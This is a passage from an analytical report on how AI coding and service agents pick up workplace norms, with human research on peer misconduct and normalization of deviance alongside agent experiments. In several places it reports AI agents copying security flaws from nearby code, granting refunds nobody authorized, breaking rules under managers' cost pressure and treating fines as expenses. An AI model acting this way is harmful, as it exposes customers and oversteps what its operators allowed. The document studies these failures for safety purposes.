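Dishonest advisers tend to seek each other out, so finding several in one office doesn't show that they influenced each other. Dimmock and colleagues addressed this problem by studying mergers. In their illustration, two firms each have branches in Atlanta and Boston. Advisers at the target firm's Atlanta branch have a history of misconduct, and everyone else has a clean record. The merger combines the two branches in each city, so the buyer's Atlanta advisers now work beside people with bad records and its Boston advisers don't. Both groups have the same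 employer and went through the same merger, so a difference in their later conduct probably comes from their new colleagues.

Advisers who gained colleagues in a merger were 37% more likely to commit misconduct if those colleagues had a history of it. The study counted the colleagues' misconduct from before the merger and the advisers' from after it, so the advisers could not have influenced their new colleagues' record.

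In a 2015 working paper on 483 mergers, Dimmock and colleagues tested other explanations. They randomly reassigned advisers to branches of their merged firm 5,000 times, and the real estimate was more than seven standard deviations above the average estimate from these random assignments. It barely changed when they added supervisors' records to the analysis, so dishonest supervisors did not explain it. Advisers from the smaller of two merging branches seemed more susceptible, though the evidence for this was weaker.

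The 37% increase is small in absolute terms. In the working paper, 1.8% of advisers committed misconduct in the three years after a merger, so the increase brings the rate to about 2.5%, or seven more advisers in every thousand. Nearly everyone who gained bad colleagues kept a clean record, though customers won't have noticed every fraud. Vaid's agents seem far more easily influenced, but their honest work kept failing, whereas an adviser can earn a living honestly.

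Dimmock and Gerken (2018) estimate in *How One Bad Employee Can Corrupt a Whole Team*, a summary of the research, that each case of misconduct leads to 0.59 additional cases. Because that is less than one, misconduct would die out in a closed group unless something kept restarting it. They also conclude that people learn bad behavior from colleagues more easily than good behavior.

Dimmock and colleagues suggest two ways coworkers could influence an adviser. Advisers might learn from coworkers that misconduct pays, how to do it and how to avoid getting caught. Or they might absorb the branch's norms, including broader ones such as a lack of respect for clients. The effect was stronger between advisers of similar age or the same ethnicity, which fits both explanations, since people talk more to coworkers like themselves and may care more about their opinion. Commission alone can't explain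 the difference between two branches of one firm. It may still be necessary, because advisers who gain nothing from cheating clients have little reason to do it, even if they know how.

The working paper also gives an example of misconduct spreading when advisers changed firms. Regulators expelled the brokerage Stratton Oakmont from the industry for fraud, and many of its advisers found jobs elsewhere. Soon afterwards, their new colleagues began committing similar frauds. This is only an anecdote, but the industry's regulator takes the pattern seriously enough to impose extra requirements on firms that employ many people from disciplined firms.

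### When the standard itself moves

The advisers' new colleagues were breaking rules that everyone in the industry knew. A workplace can also shift its standards so gradually that nobody inside notices a violation. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance in her study of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing all seven astronauts.

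Rubber rings sealed the joints in the space shuttle's booster rockets. As Barkett, Graham and colleagues recount in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026), engineers had seen and openly documented damage to the rings on earlier flights. Each time a shuttle came back safely, people took it as further evidence that this much damage was acceptable. On the night before the Challenger launch, with below-freezing temperatures forecast, engineers at the company that built the boosters argued for a delay. By then the burden of proof had reversed, so they had to show that the launch was unsafe, and they couldn't.

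Past success was much weaker evidence of safety than it felt. The shuttle had flown 24 times before. If every flight had carried the same risk of disaster, r, the chance of 24 safe flights would be (1 − r)²⁴. That is still 5% when r is 0.117, so the record could not confidently rule out a risk of one in nine per flight. This launch was also colder than any before it, so the earlier flights were not fully comparable. In the shop, 24 releases without the payment test and without incident would be equally weak evidence that skipping the test is safe.

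Barkett and colleagues list four mechanisms that recur in studies of such failures:

- Pressure to deliver makes every safety step look like an obstacle.
- People treat the absence of disaster as evidence of safety.
- The division of labor keeps warnings from those who could act on them.
- Outside overseers grow too close to the people they oversee.

They contrast this account with the "amoral calculator", who knows that a rule protects people but breaks it after working out that doing so would be to their advantage. The managers who approved the launch believed it was safe. In the terms used earlier, they had acquired a false belief, and we need not suppose that they cared less about the crew than before.

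An engineer who joined the program late would have learned that some damage to the seals was normal, probably as a technical fact supported by flight records. Nobody would have had to persuade that engineer to lower the standard, because the program had already lowered it.

Shortcuts can become normal without pressure from above. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which partly melted down in 1979, operators had got used to dealing with small anomalies informally, because nobody could keep treating every one as a potential crisis. Their workarounds gradually became standard practice. When an unfamiliar combination of faults occurred, neither their training nor their habits covered it.

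All this evidence comes from looking back at disasters. Nobody investigates a workplace that tolerated similar deviations for decades without an accident. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that their cases show how the process works, but not how often it ends in failure. But they cite a review of 33 studies that found the process in every industry it covered, including aviation, healthcare and rail, so it is not limited to NASA.

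### How corruption becomes ordinary

Vaughan's managers thought they were following the rules. In *The Normalization of Corruption in Organizations* (2003), Ashforth and Anand give a three-part explanation of how people who know that something is wrong come to do it routinely, and how they bring newcomers into it.

1. Institutionalization. Someone makes a corrupt decision, perhaps under pressure and perhaps just once. If it works, the organization builds it into its procedures, and after that people carry it out without deciding anything.
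2. Rationalization. People find reasons why the act is not really corrupt. Nobody got hurt, everyone does it, the client deserved it, or they have done enough good to be owed a little.
3. Socialization. Newcomers learn to see the practice as acceptable. They may get rewards that give them a reason to change their minds, they may start with a trivial wrong and move to larger ones, or they may give way while trying to get out of some genuine dilemma.

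The parts reinforce each other, so they don't have to follow the numbered order strictly. A routine lets people act without thinking about what they are doing, and a rationalization justifies the routine to anyone who does think about it. Newcomers learn both together, which can keep a practice going after everyone who started it has left.

Starting small works because people judge each act against the last one. An adviser who would never take a client's savings might round up a fee, then add a fee the client won't notice, then make a trade the client didn't ask for. Each act looks similar to what the adviser has already done and excused.

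Ashforth and Anand built this account from many published cases and did not test it in an experiment. It is more useful for describing how corruption can last than for estimating how often it takes hold. The merger study fits their account of socialization, but its results could also mean that the advisers just learned a profitable technique and felt no need to excuse it.

### When everyone learns too fast

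Conformity can do damage even if everyone is honest and the organization knows more than the average newcomer. Schein (1968), in *Organizational Socialization and the Profession of Management*, warned that both too much and too little conformity to an organization's norms are dangerous. March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, used a simple mathematical model to give one reason why too much conformity can be harmful.

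Reality in the model consists of m questions, each with a correct answer of 1 or −1. A person's belief on each question is 1, −1, or 0 for no opinion. The organization has its own set of accepted answers, called the "code", which starts with no opinions. Two things happen in every period.

1. People learn from the code. Where the code holds an opinion that differs from a person's, that person adopts the code's answer with probability p1.
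2. The code learns from people who know more than it does. March takes everyone whose beliefs match reality on more questions than the code's do. If most of them disagree with the code about a question, k is the number who disagree minus the number who don't. The code then switches to the majority's answer with probability 1 − (1 − p2)^k.

So p1 is how strongly the organization socializes its members, and p2 is how readily it learns from them.

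Suppose one question is whether the shop's payment test ever catches a real fault. The code's answer is no, which is wrong. Five people have more correct answers overall than the code does. Four of them have this question right and one has the same wrong answer as the code, so k = 4 − 1 = 3. If p2 is 0.3, the chance that the code's answer changes to yes in this period is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%.

During the same period, each of the four may adopt the code's wrong answer. An average of 3.6 of them keep the right one with slow socialization (p1 = 0.1), but only 0.4 do with fast socialization (p1 = 0.9). In the 34% of cases where the code fails to learn the right answer in the first period, it can learn it in the second only if at least three of the five still disagree with it. Assuming the same five people still count as better informed, the probability of that is 95% with slow socialization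 and 0.4% with fast. Over two periods, the code has an 83% chance of getting the answer right with slow socialization, but still 66% with fast.

In March's simulations, people learn from an organization's code, meaning its shared beliefs, and the code also changes in response to theirs. Fast conformity brought agreement sooner but left the organization with less knowledge in the end. The best results came when people adopted the code slowly and the code changed quickly in response to their beliefs. Each person gains by adopting the code early, since it is usually closer to the truth than the average member's beliefs. But everyone loses later, because the code can improve only by drawing on people who differ from it. Once everyone agrees with the code, nothing in the model can change, and any mistakes are permanent.

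Newcomers can help for the same reason. In March's model, they know less on average than the people they replace, but they bring back some disagreement. *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited*, which extends the model, also found that a little turnover reduces the harm from strong socialization, and that the organization benefits when members experiment in moderation.

The model is a simulation, not evidence about any real firm. Its most doubtful assumption is that the code can identify who is better informed. In the shop, developers who skip the test release sooner and may therefore look better informed. If the code learned from them, it would get worse, no matter how slowly people conformed to it.

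### Which mechanisms could work on agents

Some of these processes depend on things that people have and agents may lack, but others require little more than observing what coworkers do and storing it.

| Process | What drives it in people | Possible counterpart in agents |
|---|---|---|
| Adopting the local way of working | Seeing how colleagues work | Reading the code, records and notes |
| Treating quiet outcomes as proof of safety | A record of outcomes and a bad inference | The same |
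| Conforming to a shared code | Imitation and memory | The same |
| Learning to cheat from a colleague | A method, and pay that makes it worthwhile | A method, and a test or grader to satisfy |
| Going along to avoid trouble | Fear of the boss or of exclusion | Trained deference to whoever gives instructions |
| Handling warnings informally | Fatigue and limited attention | Limits on cost, time or context |
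| Excusing a known wrong | An identity as a decent person | Earlier excuses to copy |

The comparison is safest for the first three rows. The people in March's model have no pay, fears or self-respect, so the model applies to agents about as well as to humans. Agents may be close to its worst case. In the open-source repositories that Zhu and colleagues used, agents almost always followed a rule in an instruction file, which corresponds to a p1 of nearly one in March's model. If the agents are also copies of the same model, they start with similar beliefs, so the code has less disagreement to learn from.

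For the other rows, an agent may behave as if it had the human motive. Okamoto and colleagues tested purchasing assistants that broke rules under pressure, and we can predict that pressure will make them do so again without settling whether they were afraid of their manager. Gemini 3 Flash, which seemed to treat a fine as an expense, acted rather like the amoral calculator. Still, similar conduct can have a different cause, as Luo and colleagues argue about *Workerville*.

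Remedies may differ where the causes differ. Rest and more staff should help operators who are too tired to investigate every alarm, but would not help an agent whose summary no longer includes the rule. A person who has excused a fraud for years may resist giving up the excuse because that would mean admitting to being a fraud, but an agent that copied an excuse from a code comment has no obvious reason to defend it once someone deletes the comment.

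Human and artificial newcomers also differ in how much they keep from their previous workplace. The cardiologists Molitor studied kept part of their old practice style, and no hospital could have erased it completely. An agent with unchanged weights keeps nothing without its notes, but with them it may keep far more than a person would, as happened with notes from small chores in the experiments by Liang and colleagues.

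Selection also works differently for AI agents, since copies of a model start out identical and can't resign. But people still choose which agents and notes to keep. If a team deletes a cautious agent's notes because the agent holds up releases, and copies a faster agent's notes to every new project, its agents will become less careful even though none has learned anything from its colleagues.

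## When adopting local norms is adaptation and when it is corrosion

A developer who joins a team and starts formatting code the team's way has drifted toward a workplace norm, and few people would call that a loss. An agent that does the same is probably getting better at its job. Before we call a change corrosion, we need a way to judge the norm the agent adopted and how firmly the agent should hold it.

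### The case for adaptation

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, in *Alignment is social* (2025), argues that AI systems should align with the changing norms of the groups they work in, instead of with fixed values that developers build into them. For a workplace, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Norms are local. One team returns IDs as text and another returns them as numbers, and each is right in its own codebase.
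2. Norms are too numerous and change too fast for training to cover them. Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Room*, point out that groups class almost every action as acceptable or not, and that norms can shift within a single episode of interaction.
3. People leave most norms unwritten, often because they no longer notice them.
4. Serving people well usually means following their norms.

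So an agent that can't pick up local norms will serve people badly, however good the values it got from training.

Coding agents nearly always followed a written rule in the experiments by Zhu and colleagues, but somebody has to notice a norm before writing it down. A file listing every expectation in an office would never be complete and would soon be out of date, so writing works better for the few norms where a mistake would be serious, such as which data may leave the company. The argument for letting agents learn norms is therefore good when it concerns a team's small conventions, but weaker when agents would learn from colleagues how much risk to take. The fourth step is also doubtful in some important cases, because following a team's norms serves the team, whose customers may want something else.

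This argument depends on an ability that researchers call normative competence. An agent is normatively competent if it can notice a sanction, work out which behavior caused it, and adjust. A sanction is any response that penalizes a behavior, even one as slight as a colleague's silence.

### Telling a norm from a quirk

Wynn and colleagues tested normative competence by adding a language model to a group with a hidden norm. The group's two existing members, both running GPT-5-nano, followed a norm such as including a lightning-bolt emoji or writing the made-up word "drendal" in place of "and". The newcomer, running the small open model Gemma-3 4B, joined them to answer hard multiple-choice questions. If its message followed the norm, the members shared their reasoning, which helped it answer correctly. Otherwise they refused to share anything and gave no hint of what was wrong. The 48 norms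 tested were so arbitrary that the newcomer was unlikely to have learned them in training.

The newcomer saw 50 questions, mostly watching at first and then taking part more and more. In the simplest version, it could learn only from a record of its last ten debates. It rarely followed the norm, and its accuracy stayed below 30%. Using a Claude Sonnet model did not solve the problem.

This seems to conflict with the experiments by Liang and colleagues, where a note from a single job could change an agent's behavior. But those agents had been told what a user wanted or had just made a repair that worked, whereas the agent in the debating club had to work out what a refusal meant. Memory seems to preserve lessons much better than it helps an agent discover them.

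The researchers then added a component that rewrote the newcomer's message before sending it. The simplest version, which asked a model to make the message consistent with past conversations, did best, following the norm about 61% of the time. Some of the remaining failures are weak evidence of how well newcomers recognize a community's norms. Newcomers included a required check mark 79% of the time but used the word "true" exactly twice only 6% of the time, probably because models are bad at counting their own words.

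In the most revealing test, individual members also had quirks that nobody enforced. The newcomer copied these along with the norm, and the versions that followed the norm best generally copied the most quirks. In one case, the rewriting component correctly identified the norm of including a lightning bolt, but it also listed a star, the word "side" and the made-up word "velmish" as requirements.

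Wynn and colleagues next limited messages to 200 words and gave members long-winded quirks, such as opening with a Shakespearean sonnet, so that copying a quirk left less room for anything else. Accuracy and norm-following both fell steeply for nearly every version. With Gemma 4 31B, the strongest model used for rewriting, both fell by more than half. An agent that understood the norm should have dropped the sonnet and kept the lightning bolt. Children also copy pointless actions, apparently because they take them for norms, but they copy less when copying has a drawback.

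The simplest rewriting component is poor evidence of confusion about norms, because it was prompted to be consistent with how members communicate, which includes their quirks. Better evidence comes from another component, which was prompted to find the minimal rule separating accepted messages from rejected ones and still copied quirks, though somewhat less. An agent with this weakness could join the shop and come to treat the log file format and the skipped payment test as equally binding parts of how the team works.

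### Learning from other people's mistakes

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger models in simulated places such as a café and a post office. Each model played a newcomer with two errands, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving, and shared the space with five to nine scripted agents. One of 50 arbitrary norms applied, such as which door to use or how the queue should bend. Nothing physically prevented violations, but any agent that broke the norm got a red X that everyone could see. After 200 steps of watching and acting, the newcomer had to do new errands based on what it then believed the norm was. An attempt succeeded only if the newcomer finished both errands without breaking the norm.

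Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 55.3% of attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 24.0%. When the researchers told GPT-5.6 Sol the norm, it succeeded in 90.7%, so most of its failures came from not having worked out the norm. People reached 88%, but that figure takes the best performance on each of 25 norms, so it shows that people can solve the problems but doesn't measure how well a typical person does.

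The models learned mostly from their own violations, less from seeing others penalized with an X, and almost nothing from seeing others behave acceptably. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly believed that agents had to keep their distance from members of other social groups. It saw other agents break this supposed rule 173 times without a penalty, but kept believing it until it received an X itself. Fine-tuning a small model on related exercises raised its success on unfamiliar norms from 0% to 13.7% at best, but the model still hardly learned from watching others.

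Li and colleagues also ran a test with quirks, and the result looks better for agents than Wynn and colleagues' result. For eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had followed perfectly, they gave all the scripted agents an irrelevant habit as well. The model never mistook the habit for the norm, and it kept its perfect score on six of the eight. This may be because it is a stronger model. But Li and colleagues chose norms it had already mastered, and copying a harmless habit would not have lowered its score, whereas Wynn and colleagues counted the copying itself.

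An office's norms are harder to infer than those in either of these settings, because office sanctions are often private and delayed. Nobody in the shop gets a red X for skipping the payment test, so an agent can't tell whether the team approves of skipping it or hasn't noticed the risk.

### The case for corrosion

Suppose somebody built an agent with perfect normative competence. It could fit into a dishonest brokerage as easily as an honest one. The reward that Li and colleagues use shows why. At each step, the newcomer receives

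R = R_task − λω.

R_task is the reward for progress on the agent's errand, ω is 1 if the community sanctions the agent's move and 0 if not, and λ is the size of the penalty. The formula works well for harmless rules about doors and queues. In the shop, skipping the payment test gets the release out sooner, which raises R_task, and no developer objects, so ω is 0. The formula has no term for the harm to a customer who pays twice. If the developers complain when someone holds up a release, running the test incurs the penalty.

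Defenders of normative competence can reply that recognizing a norm doesn't oblige an agent to follow it. An agent that understands why a team skips a test is better placed to object than one that hasn't noticed that it does. But the agent also needs a reason to object, and that has to come from something other than recognizing the norm, such as its original training. An agent trained only to avoid sanctions will have no reason to object to anything its colleagues accept.

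A norm can also arise by accident. Groups can keep almost any arbitrary rule going by enforcing it, as Wynn and colleagues note, so enforcement is weak evidence that a rule is useful. Sometimes people act alike without any norm. In *Behavior is Not Enough*, Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026) had agents in groups of four decide how many points to contribute to a shared pot. The pot was multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally, so each point contributed returned 0.4 points to the agent that gave it. After every round, the researchers privately asked each agent what contribution was typical and what was acceptable.

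By the last rounds, the agents agreed more closely about what was typical than about what was acceptable. These were small, older models, and asking them the questions made them pay more, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere. But the same conduct could come from imitation, self-interest or a shared standard, and an observer who sees only the conduct can't tell which. If a repository omits a check in six places, its developers may have a standard against the check, or one of them may have forgotten it once and the others copied the code.

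Even a deliberate norm may come from people without the authority to set it. A developer can choose how to name a variable but usually can't decide that the company will stop protecting customer records. A team may also keep a dangerous practice only because nothing has gone wrong yet, a pattern known as the normalization of deviance.

### People who adapt to bad conditions

Philosophers have studied a similar problem in people, who often come to accept whatever conditions they live in. Elster (1983), in *Sour Grapes*, starts from the fable of a fox that can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. The fox stops wanting the grapes only because it can't have them. Elster calls wants that form this way adaptive preferences. He doubts that they should guide public decisions, because if we judged a society only by how well it satisfies people's wants, keeping the grapes from the fox would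 count as harmless.

In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options*, Nussbaum describes Jayamma, a woman in India who worked at a brick kiln that paid women less than men for heavier work and denied them promotion. She didn't protest, because she saw this as how things were. In a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, Nussbaum met women who had been severely malnourished and had no reliable clean water, yet had apparently felt no anger about it until a government program taught them to expect better. Nussbaum also cites a health survey taken near Calcutta in 1944, the year after a great famine, in which 45.6% of widowers rated their health as ill or indifferent, compared with 2.5% of widows, though the widows tended to be worse off.

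These cases suggest that people's contentment with a norm is weak evidence in its favor. The shop's developers, too, might once have wanted a reliable payment test, never had time to fix it, and gradually come to say that it didn't matter. An agent that read their comments would record as fact that the test doesn't matter, with no sign that the developers had ever wanted it fixed.

Nussbaum thinks Elster condemns too much, though. Children who want to fly like birds give up the wish and are probably better off. Nussbaum herself wanted to be the best opera singer in the world and adjusted to not being one. Like the fox, the children and Nussbaum stopped wanting what they couldn't have, so that alone can't be what makes Jayamma's acceptance bad. Nussbaum argues that telling these cases apart requires an account of what people have a right to expect.

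Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, instead looks for the difference in how a preference forms. Some influences work only if they stay hidden. If a cinema flashes images of ice cream too briefly for anyone to notice, people may buy ice cream because they think they fancy some. Once they learn about the images, they need another reason to keep wanting it, or they may reject the desire. Similarly, the fox can't go on believing the grapes are sour while knowing it believes this only because they are out of reach. People who deliberately adjust their ambitions to their circumstances know what they are doing, and Colburn sees no threat to their autonomy.

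Colburn's distinction suggests testing a practice by telling the agent where it came from and seeing whether the agent keeps it. Many of the copied security flaws would probably fail this test, since the agents usually recognized the flaw once someone asked them to review the code. But a practice can pass and still be wrong. A team could decide, openly and after much thought, to put its customers at risk. Nussbaum's objection therefore applies here too, and at least one criterion has to concern the results of a norm.

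Deciding which results count is harder. Terlazzo (2014) complains in *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences* that Nussbaum never clearly defines adaptive preferences. Workplaces are often easier to judge than whole lives, since almost everyone agrees that charging a customer twice is bad. Jayamma's acceptance harmed Jayamma herself, while the main worry about an agent is that its habits will harm other people. We can therefore apply these ideas without deciding whether agents have interests of their own.

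### Changes of value that seem legitimate

In *The Value Change Problem*, Ammann considers the related question of how AI should influence human values. Human values change, sometimes unobjectionably, and AI systems can affect how they change. Ammann concludes that AI should neither cause illegitimate changes nor block legitimate ones, and proposes judging legitimacy by how far people direct the process themselves. By this test, one person could come to love jazz legitimately and another illegitimately, regardless of the quality of the music.

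Self-direction is harder to apply as a criterion when views change over time. Someone could sign an agreement that binds their future self, knowing they may later disagree. They would be directing the change when they signed, but not afterward. An agent's notes raise the same difficulty, because the agent may still follow a rule in June that its team endorsed in March, even though the team has since changed its mind. The agent would then be blocking a legitimate change, despite having adopted the norm correctly.

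*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how chatbots can disempower their users, includes a rubric for judging whether a conversation distorted someone's values. Under the rubric, a user who reflects on the AI's view, adopts it and feels it is authentically theirs has learned something. The rubric also distinguishes regret about values from regret about an action only because it turned out badly.

We can't simply reverse this to judge how a workplace affects an agent. A person's feeling that a view is their own is some evidence, but an agent's statement that it endorses a norm is much weaker evidence, because the agent could have learned both the norm and the endorsement from the same notes. A better test is whether the agent can give the reason for the norm and stops following the norm where that reason doesn't apply.

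### Six criteria

These arguments suggest six questions to ask about any practice that an agent picks up at work.

1. Authority: did someone with the right to decide approve the practice, or knowingly let it stand?
2. Reasons: does the practice have a reason that still holds? For an arbitrary convention, consistency is reason enough.
3. Third parties: who pays if it goes wrong, and did they agree to take that risk?
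4. Scope: does the agent follow the practice only where the reason applies?
5. Reversibility: can people undo both the practice and its effects?
6. Openness: could the practice continue if the agent told everyone entitled to know what it was doing and why?

None of these tests is enough alone. Most harmless conventions would fail a strict test of authority because nobody formally approved them, while a manager's order to hide a data leak would pass. A test of openness would miss a reckless practice that a team announces in every release. Almost any work affects some third party, so a test of third-party effects has to consider how serious the harm is. A page that loads slowly is a nuisance, but a payment system that charges people twice can leave someone unable to pay the rent.

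The question about reasons needs more than a plausible sentence. Suppose the developers say they skip the payment test because its failures mean nothing. Suppose also that 2% of releases contain a real payment fault, that the test always fails on those, and that it fails at random on 20% of the others. These numbers are invented. The chance that a failure signals a real fault is then

0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.2) ≈ 9%.

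The developers are right that most failures are noise. But a failure has still raised the chance of a fault from 2% to 9%. If they run the test three times and it fails every time, the chance rises to

0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.2³) ≈ 72%,

assuming that the random failures are independent of one another. Two more runs would tell them a great deal, so "the test is flaky" is a reason to repeat it, not to ignore it. The calculation changes if the bank's test server is down. Random failures then come in a row, and repeating the test reveals almost nothing. The same words in a note can therefore be a good reason on Friday and a bad one on Monday.

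Reversing a norm is also easy to confuse with reversing its effects. Deleting a line from a notes file takes seconds, but the releases that went out while it was there may have wrongly charged thousands of cards. The company can refund the money, but some customers may have missed other payments by then. If the practice had exposed medical records, the company could not undo the disclosure.

### Six cases

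The table applies the criteria to cases from earlier experiments and from the shop. We assume that the lead engineer agreed to skip the payment test only while the bank's server is down, and that someone checks a payment by hand before each release that skips the test.

| Practice | Authority | Reasons | Third parties | Scope | Reversibility | Openness | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
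| Returning IDs as text | The maintainers, by long use | Consistency | Little effect | One repository | Easy until outside programs depend on it | Visible in the code | Adaptation |
| Leaving out a bounds check | Nobody | None | Users face attacks | Spreads by copying | Easy before an attack, not after | Agents rarely mention it | Corrosion |
| Giving unrequested refunds | Nobody | High ratings | The company pays | Any customer | Hard to claim back | Managers may not notice | Corrosion |
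| Agreed skip of a flaky test | The lead engineer | The bank's server is down | Customers take a small risk | This test, during outages | The test is easy to restore, a wrong charge less so | In the release notes | Adaptation while the reason lasts |
| Blunt code reviews | The team | They save time | Newcomers may suffer | Colleagues who want them | Easy to stop | Everyone sees them | Depends on who receives them |
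| Copying a careful codebase | Often nobody | It prevents attacks | Users benefit | Useful almost everywhere | Easy to lose | Visible in the code | Adaptation |

The first two cases look almost identical to an agent, which sees a pattern in nearby files and repeats it. They differ mainly in the third column. Even leaving out a bounds check, which keeps a program from using memory it shouldn't, can be legitimate. Some projects check the size of the data once, before calling any other function, and omit further checks because they would be redundant. An agent that copies the omission there is following a sensible convention. In the experiments by Sun and colleagues, though, there was no such earlier check.

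Whether the refund case is adaptation or corrosion depends on whether the company approves of the refunds. A company might want its staff to refund unhappy customers without being asked, and an agent that noticed this would be adapting well. But the simulated agent that Shao and colleagues followed had only one customer's high rating to go on, which didn't show that the company approved.

Blunt reviewing is harder to classify as adaptation or corrosion. A team of old friends may prefer "this is wrong, use a lock" to three polite paragraphs, and an agent that writes this way saves them time. The same comment could drive away a first-time volunteer. Bluntness can also change a review's content, as notes about rigor did in the experiments by Liang and colleagues, and a team that asked for a harsher tone would not want the agent to invent flaws.

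Agents wrote safer code than they did by default when the surrounding code was secure, which is the hardest case to reconcile with the view that workplace influence is inherently suspect. Nobody had persuaded them to write safer code, and the process was no better than the one that led agents to copy vulnerabilities. An agent immune to its surroundings would avoid that harm but also lose the benefit. If we considered only how the change came about, we would have to judge both cases the same way, which is another reason to include results among the criteria. But the agent may be copying security checks without understanding them, so the improvement could disappear when it moves to a careless project.

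### When the criteria disagree

Authority and the interests of third parties conflict most often. Suppose the lead engineer now agrees to skip the test on every release to meet a sales target. The engineer has the right to run the release process, and the order is clear. But the customers bear most of the risk, gain little from the speed and don't know about the trade. The engineer can decide how much of the company's time to risk, but not how much of the customers' money, at least without their knowledge. An agent that treats authority as decisive would also give way to cost-cutting managers like those in the study by Okamoto and colleagues.

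Most directives in instruction files come without a reason. Most are probably fine, and an agent that demanded a justification for each would be very hard to work with. Openness also has limits. A security team may rightly keep a flaw secret until it has a fix, so the agent shouldn't announce it in public release notes. But the people entitled to know should include someone who can object and who doesn't benefit from the silence.

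Reversibility creates a different problem, because an agent that can easily drop a norm may also drop it for bad reasons. How firmly an agent should hold a norm therefore depends on the consequences of dropping it. Ideally, an agent would give up its ID format after one sentence from a developer. But if it gives up making backups just as readily, it will stop making them the first time work gets busy.

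An agent can reasonably settle most of these conflicts by asking for more justification as the possible harm grows. If a practice can't seriously hurt anyone outside the team and is easy to undo, the agent should follow it, even if it seems silly. If outsiders could get hurt, the agent should look for a person who approved the practice and a reason that still applies. If the harm would be serious and the people at risk haven't agreed to it, approval from inside the team isn't enough. The same rule is also a reason to keep careful habits in a new place until someone explains why they aren't needed, since an unnecessary backup usually does little harm.

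The weak point is that somebody has to estimate the harm. A team that has skipped a test for two years without trouble will believe the harm is low, and an agent that has learned the team's norms may have learned that belief too. The estimate should therefore also draw on evidence from outside the team's own record, such as what the test was written to catch or what has happened at other firms.

### Who should decide

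The team should decide ordinary conventions, since it knows the work and has to live with the results of a bad choice. Whoever answers for risks to the company should make the decisions that create them. Limits have to come at least partly from outside the team when customers or the public could suffer, through contracts, professional standards, regulators and the law. Companies that develop models also set limits through training, which seems right for things that no employer should be able to order, like helping to defraud a customer. Developer-set limits are less convincing for everything else, because a developer knows very little about how a particular hospital or shipping office works, and using the same default everywhere would erase many norms that local people have good reasons to keep.

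Hadfield suggests that digital institutions might help AI systems interpret how a community judges behavior. An agent unsure about a practice could then consult a recognized source instead of guessing from old code. This would help when norms are unclear, but it would help less when a powerful group controls the source, because the agent would then receive a clear and authoritative statement of a bad norm.

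The agent is a poor final judge of local norms. Current models struggle to tell an enforced norm from a coincidence, and an agent that overrode its team whenever it disapproved would often be wrong. But it may be the only one to notice that the reason for a practice no longer holds, because it reads the script, the old note and the new failure together. It then has a duty to say so, and sometimes grounds to decline to follow the practice, but no right to impose its own norm. On the second project, where the old note advises skipping a payment test that has just failed, the agent should tell the person responsible for payments what the note says and where it came from, and ask whether to hold the release.

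## Ways to keep useful norms and catch harmful ones

Making agents more sceptical of everything around them can reduce bad copying, but it usually also makes them harder to teach. When Sun and colleagues warned agents to be careful with existing code, the agents copied fewer flaws but also learned less from secure code. A more selective method needs some way to tell good influence from bad. Most of the methods proposed so far check whether a norm is real, current or planted by an attacker, which is easier than checking whether it does harm.

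### Why general scepticism backfires

*Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) measured the trade-off in 23 open models. Each model answered quiz questions alone, then answered again after reading that several other models all agreed on a different answer. The trade-off is between resistance, which is how often a model kept a correct answer when the group was wrong, and receptivity, which is how often it switched to the correct answer when the group was right.

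On general-knowledge questions, the best published method for reducing conformity raised resistance by 7.9 percentage points but lowered receptivity by 15.3. Five methods that asked for an immediate answer showed roughly the same linear tradeoff, each raising resistance only by lowering receptivity. Having the model reason step by step first raised both in subjects where it could work out the answer itself, resistance by 7.2 points and receptivity by 9.6. On hard science questions and factual recall, it raised one but lowered the other.

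Hussain and Nielbo's explanation is that a model given only its own answer and the group's can favor one or the other, whereas a sound derivation gives it new evidence. *One Axis, No Brake* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about filters applied after a model has changed its answer, because separating harmful changes from helpful ones amounts to knowing which answer is right.

The point probably also applies to workplace norms, though they are messier than quiz questions. An agent that distrusts all its notes might ignore the advice to skip the flaky payment test, but also ignore a good note on how to run it. Running the test twice more would give it evidence that doesn't depend on the team's opinion. The warnings that worked in some of Vaid's experiments also supplied evidence, because they named the faulty test and the rule.

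### Gathering norms before the work starts

Agents also miss norms that they ought to follow. In one case, an agent changed Jinja, a Python library for filling in templates, and its work passed all 171 functional checks. But it left out the changelog entry that Jinja's contribution guide requires. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents*, describe RepoNorm, a tool that collects such norms in advance and gives them to the agent as a set of files. It records each norm as

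n = (r, s, c, e),

where r is the rule, s is the set of files it covers, c is the condition under which it applies, and e is any exception. The agent's note in the shop contains only r.

RepoNorm extracts explicit norms from contribution guides, configuration files and automated workflows. To find unwritten norms, it uses a language model to propose patterns, then searches the code for counterexamples. In Jinja, the model first proposed that every function that reduces a list to one value returns a special "undefined" value when the list is empty. But "sum" returns zero and "join" returns empty text, so RepoNorm narrowed the norm to functions that pick an item from the list. RepoNorm then accepts each candidate norm, rejects it or sets it aside for review, and labels the accepted ones as required, recommended or merely observed.

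He and colleagues tested three models on 121 tasks from six Python projects. With RepoNorm, the models met 8 to 15 percentage points more of the requirements for things like tests, documentation and changelogs. Ordinary generated documentation hardly helped, so the gain did not come from extra text alone. The models also completed more tasks, but that difference could be due to chance. The best model satisfied every functional test and every norm in only 10 of the 121 tasks, up from 4 without RepoNorm.

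Each set of norms took about nine minutes to generate, and agents that used one needed 34% more tokens and 25% more time. The projects were fairly small, and each model tried each task once under each condition.

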